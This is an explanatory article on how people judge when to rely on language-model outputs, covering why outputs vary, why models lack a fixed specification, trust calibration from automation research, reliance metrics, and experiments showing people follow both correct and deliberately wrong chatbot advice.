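# How people decide when to rely on AI outputs that vary and have no fixed specification

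## What does it mean to rely on software that has no fixed specification?

Reliance on artificial intelligence means acting on an AI system's output or handing the system a task. Research on it grew out of the study of automation, where psychologists and engineers have studied for some four decades how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators decide when to let a machine run and when to take over. Anyone with a web browser can now face the same decision when using large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person asks for a summary of a contract, some code or an opinion on a rash, gets a fluent answer within seconds, and has to decide what to do with it.

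Deciding when to rely on AI programs is harder than with ordinary software for two reasons. The same request can produce different answers at different times, which engineers call non-determinism. Most requests also have no specification that states in advance which outputs are correct for which inputs. Users therefore have to judge for themselves whether an answer is good, and they can err by accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one.

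Variation in an AI system's outputs and the lack of a fixed specification are separate problems. Making the system give the same answer to the same question every time would do little to help people judge whether that answer is correct, because they would still have no specification to check it against.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder, the routine that does the choosing, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the whole calculation starts again for the next one. Writing $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

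$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. A customer-support program must respond to a refund request, and its toy vocabulary has only four entries, each a possible next step.

| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
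| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, a thousand identical requests would lead to roughly 637 order lookups and 19 outright refusals. Refusals would fall to about one in a thousand at temperature 0.5 and rise to 79 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 1, and "temperature zero" is shorthand for always choosing that token.

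The 0.637 is the probability that the program writes "look up the order" next. Readers could mistake it for the probability that looking up the order is the right thing to do, but no step of the calculation checks the choice against what the shop owes the customer.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and each choice affects the scores for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of the text. In a chat reply, the difference may be only in phrasing. It matters more when the text controls other software. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a program that writes database queries. One run might produce a query for records with the status "active", and another a query for records that are "active" or "pending". The two queries look nearly the same but return different lists.

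### Why the answers vary

Sampling is the intended source of variation, and in principle the easiest to remove. Computers draw from a pseudo-random number generator, so anyone who fixes its starting value (the seed) and holds everything else constant gets the same text back. In practice, users may not have the controls. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. On Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on October 7, 2026, a request that sets the temperature can fail, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). NYU's help page *Effect of Temperature* reports the same about reasoning models in general, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

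Setting the temperature to zero, where a model still allows it, does not make outputs fully repeatable either. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned in its 2025 documentation that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". In September of that year, Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further from there.

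The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. In the lab's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups requests from many users into batches whose size changes with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

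When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another answer to the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation matters for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

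Running the same model on a different computing setup can change its accuracy as well as its phrasing. Yuan and colleagues ran four models, always choosing the most likely token, under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's score on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. This was the largest variation; the two models that do not write out their reasoning had standard deviations under 2 points on the same test. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that test nearly disappeared.

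The two groups disagree about part of the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this plays no role. Both agree that engineers can eliminate the problem. When the lab swapped in routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The new routines were slower, and in a separate trial the job took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for serving models to users.

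A person who rephrases a question gives the program a new input, so a different answer is not strictly non-determinism, though it will feel like it to someone who thinks they asked the same thing twice. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments by another group in which subtle changes to a prompt (the text a user sends) reversed the model's answer, even under settings with high confidence. Their account is secondhand, so it gives little indication of how often such reversals happen.

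The model itself may also have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider can put a new version behind an old name without announcing it, and Cohere warns that internal updates may invalidate its seed setting. Announced changes are frequent. Between September 22 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It also scheduled Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier carries a date in September 2025, for retirement at the end of November. Anyone who spent that year learning how Sonnet 4.5 behaves will have to start again with a successor.

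A chat window shows very little of this variation. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, observe that a single reply hides the other replies the program could have given. They suspect that users therefore believe the program has one definite answer to each question.

### Removing the randomness would not supply a specification

Four examples show how the two properties come apart.

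| | Same input always gives the same output | Same input can give different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| There is a specification | Pocket calculator | Randomised primality test with a proven error bound |
| There is no specification | Language model at temperature zero, with the version frozen and the rounding differences engineered away | Language model with sampling |

A calculator is the easy case because arithmetic determines the right answer to every sum in advance. If a calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, it is clearly broken.

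Cryptographic software uses randomised tests to check whether a large number is prime. Each round of the widely used Miller–Rabin test picks a random base and uses it to look for evidence that the number is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers. A prime passes every round. A composite number passes any one round with probability at most 1/4, and because the rounds are independent, it passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$. For twenty rounds, that is below one in a trillion. The test can be wrong and could give different verdicts on the same number, but its user still knows exactly what it guarantees. The bound holds for every composite number, including those nobody has tested, and a user who wants a lower chance of error can run more rounds.

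A language model has no fixed specification to check its answers against. If a company freezes the model's version, fixes the rounding and sets the temperature to zero, each prompt will have exactly one answer, but this does not show whether the answer is right.

Swoopes and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a logic puzzle and collected ten answers at temperature 1. In the puzzle, Keira and Clarissa each have a brother and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question was which of them has an elder brother, and the answer has to be Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers opened by naming Keira, though two of those eight went on to conclude that it was Clarissa and one that nobody had an elder brother. Since "Keira" was evidently the likelier opening, GPT-4 would probably have produced that same wrong opening every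 time at a temperature of zero.

Each round of the primality test has a fresh chance of exposing a composite number, but ten samples from one model all come from the same scores. If those scores favour the wrong answer, more samples will mostly repeat it. Outputs can also differ when nothing is wrong. Of the Feynman texts, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and the other eight gave New York City, but these answers agree because Queens is a borough of the city.

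The puzzle has a right answer, but that doesn't give GPT-4 a specification. Logic settles who has the elder brother just as arithmetic settles a sum. The calculator's maker, however, committed to returning what arithmetic requires over a stated range of inputs, and nobody made a similar commitment for GPT-4 and family puzzles. The user can therefore know that a correct answer exists and still have no prior reason to expect GPT-4 to return it.

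Many requests don't fully define what counts as a correct output. Dobslaw and colleagues discuss a template that asks for code to read a file "with telling variable names". A test can establish whether the result is valid Python, but reasonable people will disagree about which names are telling. They note that a prompt both specifies the input and modifies the program's behaviour, so the user in effect writes a small, rather vague part of the specification with each request. Nobody could complete the specification by listing every acceptable output. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations just 20 tokens long. The sums a calculator can be given are also too numerous to list, but a few short rules cover all of them, and no such rules exist for "a good summary of this contract". Developers do publish documents on how they want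 their models to behave, but these mostly set out aims and priorities.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

Long before language models existed, automation researchers encountered machines that their operators could not fully understand. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a machine is too complex to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as pressing the button or sending the email that the model drafted.

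Trust influences whether people rely on a system but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Presumably, people also use chatbots they distrust when a deadline is close.

Asking people how much they trust something is far easier than watching what they do, but their answers may not predict their behavior. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's general complacency about automation. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores caught only 18.7%, the reverse of what the scores would suggest.

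The two failures are usually called misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use of automation, often because of false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a job without much thought for the people left running it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues observed in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that operators often both misuse and disuse automation. Lee and See describe cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

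These terms need some adjustment for language models. Lee and See say people misuse automation when they inadvertently violate its "critical assumptions", which presupposes that somebody has identified those assumptions. Without a specification, there may be no definite assumptions to violate. It is more useful to judge reliance by its outcome. Over-reliance then means accepting a wrong output or delegating a task that a person should have kept. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output or not using a system that would have helped.

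When reliance is judged by outcome, someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100 will over-rely once in every hundred answers. Yet they may have made no bad decision, since checking every answer could easily be more trouble than the occasional mistake. The definitions classify single cases, so researchers have built metrics on them that combine many cases to judge a person's habits.

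### When trust fits the machine

Lee and See call the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how capable it is calibration. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Trust has functional specificity if a person trusts different parts or modes of the machine to different degrees, and temporal specificity if the person's trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

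Suppose an assistant gets 98% of unit conversions and 60% of legal citations right, and a user asks for equal numbers of each. If he expects it to be right 79% of the time on both tasks, he is correct about the average, but he double-checks conversions unnecessarily and files briefs that cite nonexistent cases. His expectations have no functional specificity because they don't vary by task. A colleague who expects 82% on conversions and 76% on citations has poor resolution, because those expectations differ much less than the assistant's actual accuracy does. If a third person still bases expectations on last year's version of the assistant, those expectations lack temporal specificity.

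Language models add a further difficulty, because even someone who knew that exactly 60% of a model's citations were good would not know whether the one on the screen was. When a model's outputs are sampled, the same question can return a real case on Monday and a fictitious one on Tuesday, with no change visible to the user. The ability to tell individual right outputs from wrong ones is usually called discrimination, and a person can have perfectly calibrated trust without it.

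### What an autopilot's user has to go on

Lee and See sort the information that trust must rest on into performance, process and purpose. Performance information is about what the automation does and has done. Process information is about how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose information is about why its designers built it, and so whether someone is using it as the designers intended.

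A pilot can know a fair amount about how an autopilot performs, how it works and what it is for. When the autopilot is holding an altitude, for example, the altimeter continuously shows whether the aircraft is keeping to the figure the pilot selected. The autopilot does this by feedback control, comparing the measured altitude with the selected one and correcting the difference. A pilot can understand that without being a control engineer. The purpose is also narrow. This mode holds an altitude, and a pilot who expects it to steer around a mountain is plainly expecting something its designers did not intend.

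People who have the information may still not use it well. Lee and See give the example of pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320.

The user of a language model has less evidence under every heading. To judge performance, the user has past experience with the system and perhaps some published test scores. But a good summary last week is weak evidence that the model will answer a tax question correctly today, and an update may have replaced the model in between. Yuan and colleagues also found that test scores can shift with the hardware. The biggest loss is probably ground-truth feedback. Someone who asks a model about a drug's side effects may never find out whether the answer was right, and without that feedback, a long history of use is only weak evidence of reliability.

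In outline, a language model generates text by scoring possible tokens, picking one, and repeating. The same process produces both correct and incorrect answers, so understanding it gives a user no reason to expect that a statement about a drug is true. A pilot who understands feedback control, by contrast, has a reason to expect the autopilot to hold altitude. Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand and which seem capable of doing the job at hand, but understanding a language model's algorithm, at best, meets only the first of these conditions.

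A general assistant's purpose is to help with nearly anything a person can type. That breadth is a large part of its appeal, but it also means that knowing the designers' intent doesn't help users tell which tasks it can handle. People who buy a narrower product, such as a tool sold only for reviewing leases, at least know what it is for.

This may make people's trust in language models unstable. Lee and See report that trust tends to be robust when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one. If this also applies to language models, a user whose trust rests only on a run of good answers could lose it after a single conspicuous error, regardless of the system's actual error rate.

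People rely on engineers without a document that lists their correct outputs. Lee and See, drawing on organisational research, explain that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, and much less because of what they know about any particular engineer. Relying on software without a specification can therefore also be reasonable if the user has other grounds for doing so. But chatbot users have no licensing board to rely on, and must often judge an answer by reading it.

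## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Researchers test how well people judge AI answers by giving them questions whose answers the researchers already know and recording what each person does with the AI's advice. The goal is appropriate reliance, commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect (Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*).

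People's ratings of their own reliance are only a rough guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their ratings explained about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

### Answer, advice, second answer

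*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score reliance that many experiments have since adopted. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, then answers again. The procedure comes from older research on how people take advice from one another.

The first answer matters because someone whose final answer matches the AI's may have held that view all along. The person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the AI merely confirms what the person already thought, since those cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They build two ratios from the other four:

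$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched}}{\text{all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person held firm}}{\text{all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Someone who always took the better of the two answers would score 1 on both.

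Suppose three people answer the same 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Working alone, each person is right on 48 of those 80 and on 12 of the other 20, for a score of 60. Each person disagrees with the AI on 44 questions, of which the AI is right on 32 and the person on 12. Each person and the AI are both wrong on eight questions, and we can assume that nobody changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

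Ruth accepts everything the AI proposes. Omar looks at each disagreement and usually picks the better answer. Pia switches to the AI's answer in three out of four disagreements, regardless of which is better.

| | Switches when the AI is right | Holds when the AI is wrong | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 32 of 32 | 0 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80 |
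| Omar | 24 of 32 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 81 |
| Pia | 24 of 32 | 3 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75 |

Ruth and Omar finish one point apart, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would conclude that they use the AI about equally well. But Omar can tell many of the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and Ruth doesn't try. If the AI got worse, Ruth's score would fall with it point for point, while Omar would catch some of the extra errors. (Neither score counts the time Omar spent thinking.)

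Either ratio can also mislead if reported alone. Omar and Pia have the same relative AI reliance but different relative self-reliance, and a person who ignored the AI completely would have perfect relative self-reliance. Adding the two ratios gives a simple check. Someone who switches at random with probability $p$ will on average score $p$ on relative AI reliance and $1-p$ on relative self-reliance, for a sum of 1 whatever the value of $p$. The ratios sum to 1 for Ruth and Pia, and to 1.5 for Omar. The excess over 1 is the difference between how often a person switches to right advice and how often they switch to wrong advice.

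This check changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. About 200 participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but this seems too generous, because participants switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, almost the same rate as for right advice. They were reluctant to change their minds, and the quality of the advice made almost no difference.

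With highlighting, participants switched to right advice in 38.9% of cases and to wrong advice in about 31%. The gap between the two rates was about 8 points, up from roughly 1.5 without highlighting, which suggests some real improvement, though each rate had a standard error of about 3 points. Schemmer and colleagues describe the 29.6% rate of switching to right advice without highlighting as severe under-reliance. That is correct judged by outcome, but being slow to take the classifier's advice was not a bad policy. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but they had chosen the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, while participants working alone were right on about 55%.

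A change in the experiment can also move the two ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the features behind the AI's answer, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only one ratio would have made examples look entirely helpful or entirely harmful.

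### Higher scores without better discrimination

People's accuracy can rise solely because they follow the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings from a German sales site, with photographs, specifications and an overall verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

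Participants saw one of four displays. The simplest gave only the overall verdict. Another added an explanation, a third added separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, and the fullest gave all three verdicts with a written explanation for each. The main measure of appropriate reliance was whether the final decision was correct, which rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the fullest.

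| | Barest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw the richest display followed both correct and incorrect advice more often, by similar amounts. Their scores rose because correct advice was three times as common as incorrect advice. If the AI had been right on only a quarter of the listings, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their scores.

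Across all four displays, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Because wrong advice was less common, this means they overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough for overriding to improve their accuracy. The AI was wrong in about 32% of the cases where they overrode it, compared with 25% of all listings. Accepting every verdict would have scored 75%, well above the participants' average under any of the displays.

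When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing them separately raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation. But both verdicts came from the same model, and the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. This control separates the effect of agreement from that of accuracy, but it also limits how far the result applies. If conflict did predict errors in a real product, and users found out how their decisions turned out, they might learn to treat conflict as a warning.

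Mishra and colleagues did not collect participants' answers before showing them the AI's, so the two reliance ratios cannot be computed from their data. A participant who already thought the price was fair also counts as having followed an AI that called it fair.

### How often people rely and when they do

Judging reliance by outcomes can lead to contradictory conclusions. The car buyers would have scored higher by following the AI more, which suggests under-reliance. But they also accepted wrong advice in about 15% of all trials, which counts as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition does not separate following the AI at the wrong rate from following it in the wrong cases.

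They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare four average scores:

- The baseline, $R_0$, is the score from always using the same source, whichever of the AI and the unaided person does better.
- The benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
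- The constrained benchmark, $R_m$, is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The actual score is $B$.

The gap between the benchmark and the actual score then splits in two:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Dividing by $R - R_0$ expresses both losses as fractions of the largest possible gain from combining the two sources. The scores can be payoffs instead of counts of right answers, so a missed tumour can lower the score more than an unnecessary scan does.

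In the worked example, always using the AI gives a baseline of 80. If the questions contain enough information to identify every AI error, the benchmark is 92, because only the eight questions that everyone gets wrong would still be answered incorrectly. The most anyone could gain over the baseline is therefore 12 points.

| | Follows the AI in disagreements | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
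|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Omar | 61% | 87 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Pia | 75% | 91 | 75 | 0.08 | 1.33 |

The ideal rate of following the AI in disagreements is 73%, since it is right in 32 of the 44. Pia follows it at almost exactly that rate and still does worst, because she follows it in the wrong cases. Omar would gain from following it somewhat more often and from choosing better when to follow it. Ruth accepts everything, and nobody who does that can score more than 80, so all of her loss counts as reliance loss. Her discrimination loss is therefore zero, but this doesn't show that she could tell good advice from bad if she tried.

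Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations had not improved their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss in score came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall might correct how often they follow it, but wouldn't necessarily help them see which answers to reject.

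Their second case, Lai and Tan's (2019) experiment on fake hotel reviews, was a poor test of teamwork. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' first answers.

The third case concerns the standard procedure of asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, so asking for a first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People using a chatbot rarely write down their own answer before reading its reply, so experiments that require this could make ordinary use look better than it is.

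The method requires knowing how well an ideal decision-maker could do, which is hard to establish. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and nothing in a question indicates whether the AI is wrong, the best policy is to accept every AI answer. The benchmark then drops to 80%, and Ruth is doing as well as anyone could. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper estimate, which in effect assumes the ideal decision-maker knows which source was right in each case. They report that their conclusions also held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

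### No agreed way of counting

Researchers across the field disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed experiments, selected from 729 search results, that were published since 2018 and measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten compare the AI's advice with the person's final decision. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which also considers the person's first answer. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence made the person's decision better or worse.

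The over-reliance rate depends heavily on which definition is used. Omar ends up with the AI's answer on 11 of the 20 questions where the AI is wrong. He had already made the same mistake on eight of them and switched from a right answer on the other three. If over-reliance means ending up with the AI's wrong answer, his rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%. If it means only switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, his rate is three out of 12, or 25%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same three cases by all 44 disagreements, which gives 7%. Comparing over-reliance rates across studies therefore requires checking their denominators.

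Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, although it barely distinguishes Ruth from Omar. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so there is more evidence about people accepting bad advice than about people rejecting good advice. Twenty studies used a procedure with more than one step, which usually included an initial answer from the participant.

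The participants and systems also differed somewhat from those in everyday use. Twenty studies recruited novices, mostly online crowd workers, and about half acknowledged that their participants or tasks were a poor match for the real setting. Seven simulated the AI instead of running one. Raees and Papangelis found mixed effects for methods of improving reliance, but studies measured reliance in so many ways that it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from people's behavior rather than the choice of measure.

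### Open-ended answers, delegated tasks and long use

All of these measures need somebody to mark the AI's answer right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed them mostly on classification tasks, where a person accepts or rejects a label, and that generated text often has no fixed ground truth. A person who asks for a summary of a contract might keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and fail to notice that the summary omits a clause, which is neither switching to the AI's answer nor keeping their own. With numerical estimates, researchers can calculate how far someone moved towards the advice. A person who first says 40, sees the AI's answer of 100 and settles on 70 has moved halfway, but there is no obvious way to make the same calculation for a summary. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also assumes people choose either their own answer or the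 AI's, and doesn't suit cases where they arrive at something in between.

Personal and moral questions may have no right answer to judge AI advice against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead examines which AI advisers people choose when the advisers match people's own decisions and values in different ways. These choices are a measurable form of reliance, but classifying them as over-reliance or under-reliance requires a separate standard for good advice.

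The experiments avoid the complication of AI answers that vary. Mishra and colleagues generated their advice once, at temperature zero, and stored it, so everyone who judged a given car saw the same advice. With a chatbot whose answers vary, researchers would have to decide whether to score a person's reliance using the answer that person received or the range of answers they could have received.

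When people delegate a whole task, they usually have no first answer of their own. Someone who asks an AI system to build a financial model has not already built one to compare it with, and the finished model contains hundreds of choices, some good and some bad. Whether delegating was a mistake depends on what the person would have produced alone and how long it would have taken. Researchers could estimate this by assigning similar people to do the work unaided. They would then know whether delegation helped on average, but not whether a particular person was right to delegate a particular task.

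Long use also makes reliance harder to measure, because the person may change along with the system. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure one-off interactions and rarely look at whether people lose skills. Such a loss might not change the two reliance ratios at all. Suppose that after a year of using the AI, Omar's unaided score falls from 60 to 52, with 44 correct answers on the 80 questions the AI gets right and eight on the 20 it gets wrong. He still switches to the AI's answer in 27 of the 36 cases where he should, and keeps his own in six of the eight cases where he should. Both ratios are still 0.75, but his final score has dropped from 81 to 77, and he would now do better by accepting every AI answer.

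## Do people rely on language models too much or too little?

People rely on language models both too much and too little, and researchers can bring out either mistake through their choice of questions, participants and AI accuracy. The most striking evidence of over-reliance comes from experiments that deliberately used wrong AI answers. Much of the evidence for under-reliance comes from studies comparing human advisers with algorithms, some of which predate chatbots. A large medical trial published in 2026 found a less familiar failure, in which people got little benefit from chatbots that could answer correctly.

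### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone. The other 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles, at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short rationale either way.

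Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they recorded only people's answers, not how hard people thought about them. Their count of surrenders therefore includes people who checked the wrong advice carefully and still found it convincing, as well as people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. There were probably many people in the second group, since people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong.

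The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by 14.3 points. If all of that loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles where participants opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases where someone followed wrong advice, that person would have answered correctly without it. That harm is serious but much smaller than the 79.8% figure suggests. Right advice also raised accuracy by more than wrong advice lowered it, so participants with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without one.

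They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Participants who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the others.

In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

| On puzzles where participants opened the chat | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
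|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Difference | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |

Many people could evidently tell right advice from wrong when they had a reason to try. The puzzles made this easier, because anyone can check that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat fit the description. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Time pressure had no such benefit in another experiment. People with 30 seconds per puzzle followed right advice 67.4% of the time and wrong advice 72.3% of the time, although the difference from people with unlimited time was not statistically reliable.

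### Film questions and the missing "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would admit that they had no answer, which the puzzle experiments had not measured. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, they asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

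The researchers chose these details because online text rarely mentions them, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Stronger models were often right on most of the questions, but GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one, which was about a vehicle in an Italian comedy.

In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. All of the advice was wrong. The researchers had stored three wrong answers to each question in advance and showed one at random to anyone who asked.

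Declining had no advantage in that experiment, because a wrong answer cost nothing. Three further experiments therefore compared people who had no money at stake with people who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first of these, the results with money at stake were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 21% | 2% |
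| Answered correctly | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, 0–100 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

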